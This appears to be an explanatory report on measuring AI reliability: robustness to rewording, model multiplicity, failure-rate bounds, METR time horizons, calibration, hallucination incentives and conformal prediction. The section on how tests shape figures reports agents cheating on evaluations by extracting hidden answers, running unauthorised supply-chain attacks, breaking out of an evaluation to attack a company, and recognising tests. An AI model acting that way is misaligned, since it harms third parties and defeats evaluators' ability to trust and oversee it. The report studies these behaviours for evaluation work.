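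In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024) added irrelevant remarks to school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Such remarks lowered accuracy by up to 65% across the models in the study.

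Those models are old, and it would be a mistake to apply the figures to current ones, but the sensitivity remains. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that the phrasing of a user's input affects how sycophantic a model is, meaning how readily it tells people what they want to hear. Since each new version of a model may react to different details, the organisation using it has to repeat the test after every update.

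The result should be compared with a baseline, the share of decisions that change when the tester repeats the input exactly. If that share is 3%, and 8% of decisions change after rewording, only about five percentage points come from the wording. A system that approves everybody would pass this test, so a second test is needed. Ribeiro and colleagues also make changes that *should* matter, and check that the output moves in the right direction.

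Somebody has to decide which changes to an input are irrelevant, and this can be contentious. Most people would agree that the font of a CV should not affect a hiring score, but they may disagree about whether a gap in employment should. A system that passes a test on fifty rewordings may also still fail on the next one.

### Comparing equally accurate models

A person's result from a scoring model may also depend on choices that have little to do with that person, such as which records developers hold back for testing or which random numbers they start training from. Two models that differ only in these choices can have the same accuracy but make different errors, so they may treat the same person differently.

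Accuracy doesn't show how often two models agree on individual cases. Suppose two models each decide the same 1,000 loan applications and each get 100 wrong, so both are 90% accurate. They could make the same 100 errors and agree on every application, or make entirely different errors and disagree on 200.

*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2020) provides two measures of how much predictions depend on the choice between models with nearly the same accuracy. *Discrepancy* is the largest share of people whose prediction would change if the developer switched to a single competing model. *Ambiguity* is the share of people who would get a different prediction from at least one of the competing models. The paper applies both measures to data on defendants in Florida, where the task was to predict whether a person would be arrested again. When competing models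 could be up to one percentage point less accurate than the best model, discrepancy was 17% and ambiguity was 44%.

They could calculate these figures exactly because they used simple linear models. For a neural network, a developer can only train a sample of models, perhaps 50 with different random starting points, keep those whose accuracy is close to the best, and count the people for whom the models' predictions differ. That count is a minimum, since training another model might reveal more such people. It also depends on how much accuracy the developer will give up, so the report should state that tolerance.

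Models that perform about equally on familiar data can also perform differently on new data. D'Amour and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained several models to read photographs of the retina, changing only the random starting point. The models performed almost equally on the standard test, but their results varied more on images from a type of camera that was absent from the training data. A hospital that bought one of these models could not have told from the standard test whether it would work well with the hospital's own camera.

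When retrained versions of a model disagree about a person, that person's case deserves a second look. The disagreement does not show which version is right, though, and versions that agree may share the same error. The provider can retrain a model fifty times, but the bank or agency that deploys it usually cannot, so it has to ask for the results as a condition of purchase.

### Predicting failures with a second model

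An assessor is a separate model that predicts where a system will succeed. To build one, a developer collects cases the system has already handled, records which ones it got right, and trains the assessor to predict this from features of each case. The developer then checks the assessor's predictions on cases it has not seen.

Zhou and colleagues give the example of a data team that wants to use language models to tidy up messy records. The team sends a record to a model only if the assessor forecasts a correct result, and it can also use the forecasts to pick the cheapest model that is likely to succeed.

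Suppose a system would get 200 of 1,000 records wrong. An assessor sets aside 200 records for staff to process by hand, including 120 that the system would have got wrong. The system then makes 80 errors on the remaining 800, so its error rate falls from 20% to 10%. However, staff must also process 80 records that the system would have handled correctly. Setting records aside at random would have left the error rate at 20%.

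José Hernández-Orallo of the Technical University of Valencia has worked on this problem for years with colleagues there and in Cambridge. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Zhou, Pacchiardi, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues rated about 16,000 test questions on 18 scales, such as how much specialist knowledge or how many steps of reasoning a question demands. An assessor model given only these ratings predicted whether models such as GPT-4o would answer correctly, with about 88% accuracy according to Microsoft Research. That accuracy has to be compared with always predicting "correct", which would be right 80% of the time for a model that answers 80% of the questions correctly. The ratings have the advantage that people can read them and see why the assessor predicts a wrong answer.

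Assessors do much worse on unfamiliar material. In *100 instances is all you need*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (2024) tried to forecast a new language model's results after testing it on about a hundred questions, using records from older models. This worked about as well as a full test when the new questions resembled the old ones, but when the questions came from a different source, the forecasts were worse and no method was clearly best. Pacchiardi and colleagues took this as a sign that these models are inherently not very predictable.

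People cannot safely predict where a model will fail from how difficult a task seems to them. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) compared several generations of models on tasks such as addition and anagrams. Newer models did better overall, but people could not rely on them to be error-free at any level of difficulty, even on tasks humans find easy. They were also more likely to give a wrong answer where an older model would have avoided the question. The models in that study date from 2023 or earlier, and current ones get many more easy questions right. It is still probably unwise to assume that a system that can solve a hard problem will solve a similar but easier one.

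### Putting a limit on rare failures

A tester who sees no failures can still estimate an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *n* = 300 and *p* = 1%, this is about 5%, and it is smaller for higher failure rates. After 300 trials without a failure, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. By what statisticians call the rule of three, the 95% upper limit after *n* trials without a failure is about 3/*n*.

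Three hundred trials without a failure may be weak assurance. A system that fails on average once in 10,000 uses would pass such a test 97% of the time, yet it would fail about 100 times in a million uses. To put the upper limit on the failure rate at 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure.

The same calculation applies to a run of successes. In late 2026 AISI tested OpenAI models on a simulated attack against a company network. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%. A set-up error had also placed both models further inside the network than AISI intended, so the task was easier than planned.

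Very large samples can reveal rare behaviour that small ones miss. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* cites OpenAI's own safety documentation, in which a simulation with 54,218 coding tasks produced 34 serious flags for GPT-6 Astra and 73 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's rate is about 6 in 10,000, so a test of 300 such tasks would most likely have produced no flags, while a million would produce more than 600. These counts also depend on the monitor that raises the flags, which can miss things.

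All this assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred rewordings of one question are closer to one trial than to 300. In an incident AISI disclosed in 2026, agents under test took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Across 122 runs of seven models, AISI counted 19 such actions, which occurred in 10 of the runs and clustered in a few connected behaviours. Treating these as 19 independent failures would overstate how much evidence there is about how often such actions occur.

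Since 30,000 trials may be too expensive, researchers have looked for ways to forecast rare behaviour from fewer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025), mostly at the AI company Anthropic, estimate the *probability* that a model would produce a bad output for each question, even if that is one in a million. A test normally records only whether a bad output appeared. With this method, a thousand questions that all look safe yield a thousand different probabilities, and the largest carry information about the danger in questions nobody has tried.

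One forecasting method takes the probability *p* that each test question produces a given behaviour and converts it into −log(−log *p*). The highest values lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the share of questions that exceed them. Extending the line gives an estimate of the highest probability among many more questions. The forecasts held up when the number of questions grew by as much as a thousandfold, for behaviours that included help with dangerous chemistry. They will fail if real users ask different kinds of questions from the testers, and above all if some users deliberately search for one that triggers the behaviour.

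*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies an even harder case, in which outputs are so rare that ordinary sampling would practically never produce them. The better of its methods samples mainly the inputs most likely to cause the output, then corrects the estimate for that bias. This method outperformed ordinary sampling but was tested only on small models.

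### Reliability over long tasks

An AI agent works through many steps, such as opening files, running programs and sending messages, and an error in any of them can spoil the result. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and the steps are independent, the probability that all 100 steps of a task succeed is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To complete 99% of 100-step tasks without an error, the agent would need to get each step right 99.99% of the time.

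The steps in a real task are seldom independent. An agent may notice that a program does not run and fix it, which makes long tasks more reliable than the formula predicts. It may also misunderstand the assignment at the start and get every later step wrong. Testers therefore get a better estimate by measuring success on whole tasks.

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, to measure how an AI agent's chance of success varies with the length of a task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled people first do most of the tasks, and METR records how long they take. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the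 human time at which the curve crosses 50%. A horizon of two hours refers to tasks that would take a person two hours, however long the agent needs.

The curve also gives an 80% horizon, which is much shorter. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists METR's values as they stood in October 2026, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
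| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

Between the two Claude models, the 50% horizon more than doubled while the 80% horizon rose by about 40%. The intervals are too wide to conclude that the 80% horizon really grew more slowly, and METR finds that the two follow similar trends in the long run. The 80% horizon is the better guide for a manager who wants to hand over work without checking it, though one in five tasks of that length still fails.

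METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Extending the curve for Claude Opus 4.6 to 99% gives a horizon of about 20 seconds, but this figure probably reflects the shape of the curve more than the model's abilities.

A 50% success rate can mean that an agent has an even chance on every task, or that it always succeeds on half of them and always fails on the rest. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks that take humans 90 minutes to three hours, a range that includes the model's 50% time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the remainder. Most of the uncertainty about GPT-5 was therefore about which tasks it could do. METR's curve is in effect an assessor whose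 only input is how long a task takes humans, and an assessor with better inputs could predict a good deal more.

These models are no longer the newest. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports on METR's update of November 2026. By then, models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that models could finish was doubling roughly every 3.6 months, but no model met the standard on work that calls for judgement. METR's own account, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

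Results from daily work are more modest. The Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports OpenAI's figures for its own research staff. Agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. The rate was 79% for monitoring model training but 25% for writing the code that runs the models. OpenAI cautions that staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the agents improved.

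By these numbers, the 50% point for OpenAI's research work was around two or three hours, compared with a working week on METR's tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from such gaps that benchmark curves badly mislead people about what agents can do in practice. He is right to warn against reading the charts as forecasts about real jobs, but the two figures measure different things. METR says that its tasks are self-contained and can be marked by software, and that it times people who are new to them. OpenAI's staff already know their projects and would need less time for the same work. Anybody planning to use an agent should treat a published horizon as a reason to run a trial on their own work, sorted by type of task.

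### How the test shapes the figure

A success rate also depends on which tasks the testers chose. When METR enlarged its collection of tasks in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% (METR, 2026), although the models had not changed.

The measurement also depends on what counts as success. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such attempts, so METR could not give a single reliable figure. A tester who looked only at the final answers would have counted some of the cheating as skill. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

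The rates at which agents exceed their instructions are even harder to interpret. In September 2026, AISI published a test in which agents worked on a simulated security exercise. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack on software outside the permitted scope in 29.2% of runs. Such an attack plants harmful code in a program that others will install. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. If runs are independent, the probability of at least one such attack in ten runs is about 97% for Astra and 48% for Sol. Even Sol's rate would therefore be unacceptable in an agent that works every day.

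OpenAI's own test, described in *GPT-6 Astra*, ranks the same two models the other way round. It measures whether a model that faces a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none. Both results may well be correct, because the tests put the models in different situations. OpenAI built its test after an incident in July 2026, in which its agents broke out of an evaluation and attacked the company Hugging Face. Astra may have learned to avoid this kind of overreach without learning to respect limits in general. A buyer who saw only one of the two results would draw the wrong conclusion about which model is safer. OpenAI cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

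Small details of AISI's set-up also affected the results. The testers had switched off the filters that normally block such attacks, so the 29.2% figure applies to the model without its usual safeguards. Astra often requested permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. AISI then reworded the instructions to limit the exercise to a list of local systems, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack, as Help Net Security reports.

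According to AISI, the main limitation is that a model may notice that it is in a simulation and behave differently. This could distort the rate in either direction, since a model might take more liberties if it believes nothing is real, or behave better if it believes someone is watching. Running the same simulation more times would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this distortion. The problem seems to be growing. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had.

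Testers can make a simulation more realistic, and AISI found information from earlier incidents valuable for assessing how models behave. Such tests work well for checking whether a known failure will recur. According to AISI, detecting failures that no earlier model has shown is an urgent and unsolved technical problem.

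## Getting confidence estimates that match actual error rates

A failure rate describes a system as a whole, but someone who has to act on a single output needs to know how likely that output is to be wrong. Many systems therefore attach a probability to each output. These probabilities are *calibrated* if they match actual frequencies, so that about 70% of the outputs given a 70% probability of being correct are correct. Checking calibration requires a batch of cases with known outcomes, because a single output may be right or wrong even if its probability was accurate.

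### Comparing confidence with results

Suppose a program reads the amount due from 1,000 scanned invoices and gives its confidence in each reading. Staff look up the true amounts, sort the invoices into bins by confidence, and compare each bin's average confidence with its share of correct readings.

| Confidence | Invoices | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 100 | 55% | 62% | 7 points too low |
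| 60–70% | 100 | 65% | 65% | none |
| 70–80% | 200 | 75% | 70% | 5 points too high |
| 80–90% | 200 | 85% | 74% | 11 points too high |
| 90–100% | 400 | 97% | 85% | 12 points too high |

The average confidence in the top bin implies 12 errors in 400 invoices, but the program made 60. An office that paid those invoices unchecked would make five times as many wrong payments as it expected. The gap in the lowest bin may be due to chance, since the share correct among 100 invoices can easily be off by nearly ten points either way. For the 400 invoices in the top bin, the margin is under four points, so chance is a poor explanation for the 12-point gap.

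*Expected calibration error* (ECE) reduces the table to one number, the average gap weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

ECE = Σᵢ (*n*ᵢ/*n*) × |*c*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ|

Here *n*ᵢ is the number of cases in bin *i*, *n* is the total, *c*ᵢ is the average confidence in the bin and *a*ᵢ is the share correct. For the invoices this gives 0.1 × 7 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.2 × 11 + 0.4 × 12 = 8.7 percentage points.

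*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the ECE depends on how the tester draws the bins. If all 1,000 invoices went into a single bin, the underconfidence at the low end of the scale would cancel some of the overconfidence at the high end, and the ECE would fall to 7.3 points even though the program had not changed.

Some prefer the Brier score, which doesn't require grouping predictions into bins. It is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability that an answer is right and *y* is 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong, so lower is better. Overstating confidence raises the score on average. Someone who is right 70% of the time and says so can expect a score of 0.21, while someone with the same record who always claims certainty can expect 0.30.

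### Calibrated but uninformative

If the program gave every invoice a confidence equal to its overall accuracy, 75.5%, its ECE would be zero, but the scores would not help staff decide which invoices to check. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses this case to distinguish calibration from discrimination, the ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones. A fraud model that assigned the average fraud rate to every claimant would have the same defect.

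The Brier score reflects the difference. The program that gives every invoice the same confidence would score 0.185. A second calibrated program might give half the invoices 55% and the other half 96%, so the office would know which half to check. Its ECE would also be zero, but its Brier score would be better, at 0.143.

The AUROC, a common measure of discrimination alone, is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometry that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle, and state a probability for each. After an audit removed 13, the model attempted the other 87. Its stated probabilities had an AUROC of 0.714. A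 mathematician could use them to decide which problems to give the model first. But halving every probability would leave the AUROC unchanged, so it can't be used to check whether the model settled about 70% of the conjectures it rated at 70%.

### Correcting confidence on held-out data

A developer who knows how far off a system's confidence is can correct it without retraining the system. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists three standard methods, including histogram binning, which replaces each confidence score with the share of outputs in its bin that were correct. The invoice program would then report 85% wherever it now reports a confidence above 90%.

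Temperature scaling and Platt scaling fit a smooth curve instead. For a yes-or-no question, both can work on the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a single number. Dividing by 2 turns 97% into 85%, which suits the top bin, but it also turns 55% into about 52%, when the program actually read 62% of those invoices correctly. Platt scaling has two adjustable numbers:

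new log-odds = *a* × old log-odds + *b*

With *a* = 0.38 and *b* = 0.41, the five average confidences in the table become 62%, 66%, 70%, 74% and 85%. All are within one percentage point of the observed shares.

The developer has to fit these numbers on held-out data, meaning cases not used in training. A system may get 99% of its training examples right, so a confidence of 97% would look too low there, and the correction would raise it when it should lower it. The developer should then test the correction on another batch of cases, because any method can fit chance patterns in the data used to fit it.

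Temperature and Platt scaling normally preserve the ranking of cases, so they cannot make an uninformative score informative. If the program's confidence were unrelated to whether it read an invoice correctly, a good correction would move every confidence close to its overall accuracy of 75.5%.

### Three sources of confidence in a language model

A language model assigns a probability to every token it outputs, and for a multiple-choice question the probability of the letter "B" can serve as its confidence in answer B. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reproduces OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which show that these probabilities were well calibrated before reinforcement learning, the stage at which developers reward the answers they want, and less so afterwards. Confidence in free text is harder to calculate from token probabilities. A ten-word sentence whose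 words each had a probability of 90% has a probability of about 35% as a whole, even if the only doubt was about phrasing. Many commercial providers also don't show customers the token probabilities.

The simplest alternative is to ask the model how sure it is. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), which advocates models built on numerical records, argues that the reply is only more generated text, because the model has learned how people express confidence, not how often it is right. Still, research cited in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* found that models trained on human ratings can state confidence that is more reliable than their token probabilities. But *I-CALM* (2026) cites evidence that the same kind of training can amplify overconfident language. Both can be true, because a stated 90% may be closer to the model's actual accuracy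 than a token probability of 99% and still be too high.

A third method is to ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, to be given only if known, and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in autumn, but the disagreement alone would have shown that the answers were unreliable. This method needs no access to the model's internals, but it multiplies the computation needed and doesn't detect mistakes that the model repeats. When the same researchers asked ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", the model answered 2 or 3 every time, although there is only one.

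A company can check and correct confidence estimates from any of these sources as in the invoice example. For agents, *Blind Spots* (2026) describes a procedure that accounts for variation in stated confidence between runs. Before the agent attempts a task, the tester shows it the task, asks five times for its probability of success, and averages the answers. The agent then attempts the task repeatedly, and the tester compares the average estimate with the actual success rate, counting runs that crash as failures.

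### Does training reward confident guessing?

Kalai and colleagues, three of them at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech, offer an explanation of why language models produce confident falsehoods, usually called hallucinations. The explanation has one part for each of the two main stages of training.

In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. They prove that this produces errors even if every statement in the text is true. Their proof turns the model into a classifier that sorts statements into valid and invalid, counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. It then relates the two error rates:

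error rate of the model ≥ 2 × error rate of the classifier − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

|*V*| and |*E*| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements. For a birthday there are 364 wrong dates to one right one, so this term is tiny. The last term, *δ*, measures one kind of miscalibration, and pretraining tends to make it small. If nothing in the data helps to tell the true birthday from the others, the classifier can only guess, and the model will mostly be wrong.

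They also derive a rule of thumb for facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items seen only once in a sample to estimate how much remains unseen. A pretrained model that never made errors would therefore have to be badly calibrated in their sense.

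The second part concerns later training and the tests that developers use to compare models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by answering "I don't know", so developers who select models by such scores will end up with models that guess. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know".

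Their remedy is to state a threshold *t* in each question and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for an error. At a threshold of 75% the deduction is 3 points, so an answer with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − 3(1 − *p*) on average. This average is above zero only if *p* exceeds 75%.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* reports an experiment with 4,326 factual questions. Four models each answered every question twice and abstained if they judged their own two answers inconsistent. Based on the score table, this reduced GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% of questions to 14%, and its correct answers from 49% to 42%. Customers would probably prefer this, but GPT-5 would drop on a leaderboard that counts only correct answers. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the same method improved every model's score, even where errors carried no penalty.

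The experiment also showed that the models were overconfident. Without the consistency check, all four scored below zero when each error carried a 3-point penalty, so each would have done better by never answering. Their negative scores mean that fewer than 75% of the answers each model gave were right, even though the models had been told when answering was worthwhile. A limitation acknowledged in the paper is that real users rarely state such a threshold.

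In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) reject the whole explanation. They argue that a transformer, the design behind today's language models, continues patterns of words and contains nothing that could register whether a claim is true. On this view, a model cannot choose between guessing and abstaining, and it produces "I don't know" as it would any other phrase, when it fits the pattern. They report that hallucinations disappeared when an external program checked each claim against a structured body of facts and blocked those that failed.

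That result supports external checking, but incentives still appear to affect how often models give wrong answers. In the four-model experiment, the models abstained more often as the stated threshold rose. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that rewarding "I don't know" during training significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models.

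Whether hallucinations are inevitable depends partly on how they are defined. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model will hallucinate on some inputs. But OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a system that uses a fixed list of answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would be useless for most of what people want from a chatbot.

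Wei Xing, an assistant professor writing in ScienceAlert, doubts that companies will adopt the remedy. He argues that users want a confident answer to any question, and that checking whether a model's confidence is high enough takes much more computation than guessing. The consistency check above, for instance, runs the model three times for each question.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) is the most direct test of the incentive explanation so far, but it is inconclusive. Naboulsi registered his predictions, then put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to open models at different stages of training. The rate of fabricated citations rose from 4.8% before later training to 56.7% after it. Asking for sources sharply increased fabrication in the fully trained models but not in the three original pretrained ones, and asking for a longer answer did not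 have the same effect. One would expect this pattern if training had rewarded answers that look well sourced.

However, Naboulsi had also predicted that fabrication would rise most where it was most tempting, and it did not. He points out that the models may be following the instruction to supply citations, and calls the incentive explanation "possibly, but not proven". Settling the question would require training otherwise identical models with different rewards. The trained models in his study were also fairly small, so the 56.7% figure is weak evidence of the rate in leading commercial models.

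### Measurements from 2026

ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested the stated confidence of 15 commercial models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some required careful calculation or spatial reasoning. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for something a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. A volunteer with internet access answered the same questions at one minute each.

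| Who answered | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 |
| Human volunteer | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning effort | 0.117 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 0.121 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 0.141 |
| Random guessing with a stated confidence of 25% | 0.1875 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

Five of the 15 models scored worse than they would have by guessing at random and stating 25% confidence in each guess. Someone who claimed to be certain of every answer and was wrong 37% of the time would get the same score as Flash-Lite. Flash-Lite was one of Google's newer models, so buyers cannot assume that a recent release is better calibrated than an old one.

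The Brier score mixes calibration with accuracy, which makes the top of the table harder to interpret. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 82.7% of the questions correctly and the volunteer 70.5%, yet their Brier scores are almost equal. The volunteer must have been better at recognising which answers were doubtful. ffrench-Constant and colleagues also say that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, but the evidence for this is weak because the two leading models have the same score to three decimal places.

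Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four types of question. Its predecessor, Opus 4.5, was one of the four models that scored below zero for overconfidence on factual questions. The contrast shows the risk of applying a calibration result from one task to another. It does not show that Anthropic fixed the problem, because both the models and the tests differ. Newer models have since replaced most of these, and a company that wants to rely on stated confidence should make a reliability table from its own questions.

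### Returning a set of answers

Calibration methods improve the confidence estimate for a single answer. Conformal prediction instead returns a set of answers and guarantees how often the set contains the right one, even if the underlying model is not calibrated. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* mentions the method as a way to impose reliability on a model from outside.

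The company whose system sends consumer complaints to one of five departments might accept sets that omit the right department 10% of the time.

1. Staff establish the correct department for 99 past complaints that played no part in training.
2. For each one, they compute an error score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct department. A probability of 70% gives an error score of 0.30.
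3. They sort the 99 scores from smallest to largest and take the 90th as the limit. The rule is to multiply the number of cases plus one by the desired success rate, here 100 × 0.9, and round up if necessary. Suppose the 90th score is 0.85.
4. For a new complaint, the system returns every department whose error score would be 0.85 or less, which means every department with a probability of at least 15%.

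If the model gives "billing" 96%, the set contains only billing. If it gives billing 60%, delivery 30% and the others very little, the set contains billing and delivery. If it gives each of the five departments 20%, the set contains all five. The size of the set shows how uncertain the system is, and a company may have a rule for handling larger sets.

The guarantee comes from a counting argument. If the new complaint is of the same kind as the 99 old ones, its error score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among all the scores. The score therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and whenever it is, the set includes the correct department. The guarantee holds even for a bad model, but the sets will be too large to be of much use.

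The 90% is an average over all complaints. Suppose 900 of 1,000 complaints are in English, and their sets contain the right department 95% of the time, while the rate for the 100 in other languages is 45%. The overall rate is 90%, so the company has kept its promise even though the sets miss the right department for more than half of the complaints in other languages. The company can set a separate limit for each group, but then it needs enough past cases from each. To allow a 10% error rate, it needs at least nine per group, and with only nine, the limit is the largest error score among them.

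A company that acts only on sets with a single department also loses the assurance, because the error rate among those complaints may be higher than average. The long-run success rate depends on which 99 complaints the staff happened to pick. It will typically be within about three percentage points of 90% with a batch of 99 complaints, and within about one point with 999.

The counting argument fails once new cases stop resembling the old ones. If the company launches a product that customers complain about in unfamiliar terms, the error scores may rise while the limit stays at 0.85. The sets will then omit the right department more often than the stated rate. The system will not detect this, so somebody has to watch for drift. Sets are also hard to form when the output is free text, because there is no short list of possible answers to draw from.

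### When the probability is itself a guess

All the methods for correcting confidence produce a single probability, and Gray (2024), in *Speculations on Uncertainty and Humane Algorithms*, argues that one number cannot express a lack of information. His example is a medical tool that estimates the risk of sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing stops and starts during sleep. For one set of inputs, it returns 30.9% and the label "low risk". It would show about the same figure whether the probability lay between 29% and 33%, which would give a doctor reason to consider the estimate stable, or between 5% and 95%, which would mean the tool had almost no information about such a patient.

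Calibration does not show how much data supports an individual estimate. When a tool gives many patients a 31% probability, that figure may be accurate for the group as a whole, even if the tool has seen thousands of patients like one of them and hardly any like another.

The same loss of information can put members of small groups at a disadvantage. Suppose a bank lends only if it can be confident that at least 85% of similar applicants repay. In the past, 90% of borrowers repaid in both a large group (900 of 1,000) and a small one (18 of 20), but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 88% to 92% for the large group and from about 70% to 97% for the small one. A program that compares the lower end with 85% accepts applicants from the large group and rejects those from the small one. Gray, following work by Goodman and Flaxman, calls this uncertainty bias. It can arise even if the data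 contain no prejudice, because the program has no way to report that there is too little information and treats the applicant as a bad risk instead.

However, the reliability of a range depends on the method that produced it. A range based on how much retrained versions of a model disagree would miss any error they share. Conformal prediction does not fully solve the problem either, because its output may not show whether the uncertainty comes from the outcome itself or from a lack of information. For example, it may return both "yes" and "no" on whether a loan applicant will repay, both for an applicant from a well-documented group in which half repay and for one about whom the bank knows nothing.

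Gray proposes requiring the software to pass on the range as well as the estimate. He also suggests writing "31 out of 100" instead of 31%, and saying what the 100 are. A patient could otherwise take 31% to mean 31% of similar patients, 31% of nights or 31% of their time asleep.

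## Limiting what the system may decide or do

An accurate probability does not determine what should happen next. A benefits office that knows a claim has a 90% chance of being fraudulent could stop the payment, write to the claimant, hand the file to an investigator or do nothing. The office should first ask whether it needs a probability at all. If it does, somebody has to decide which of these steps the software may take alone, and at what probability.

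### Fixed rules or a learned model

In *Probability is not a bug*, the British law firm Freeths advises financial companies to first ask whether a deterministic system would serve them better. Such a system follows written rules and always gives the same output for the same input. Freeths argues that many failures people blame on poor oversight of AI are mistakes about where to deploy it.

Rules are usually better than a trained model when the law fixes the answer. If a pension starts at 67, a program can work out a person's age from the date of birth and get every case right. A model trained on past pension files might be right 99.9% of the time, but would then make 1,000 wrong decisions in every million, for no benefit. Officials can also quote the rule to anyone who asks, and change it on the day the law changes.

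Aidid argues in *Toward an Ethical Human-Computer Division of Labor in Law Practice* that failures are easier to spot in deterministic tools. If the space bar does not move the cursor, the typist notices at once. A language model may draft a legal brief that argues badly or cites court decisions that don't exist, and both failures are harder to see. But this advantage of deterministic tools applies only when software departs from its instructions. Robodebt applied its averaging rule as written for years, and because the fault was in the rule itself, the system appeared to be working.

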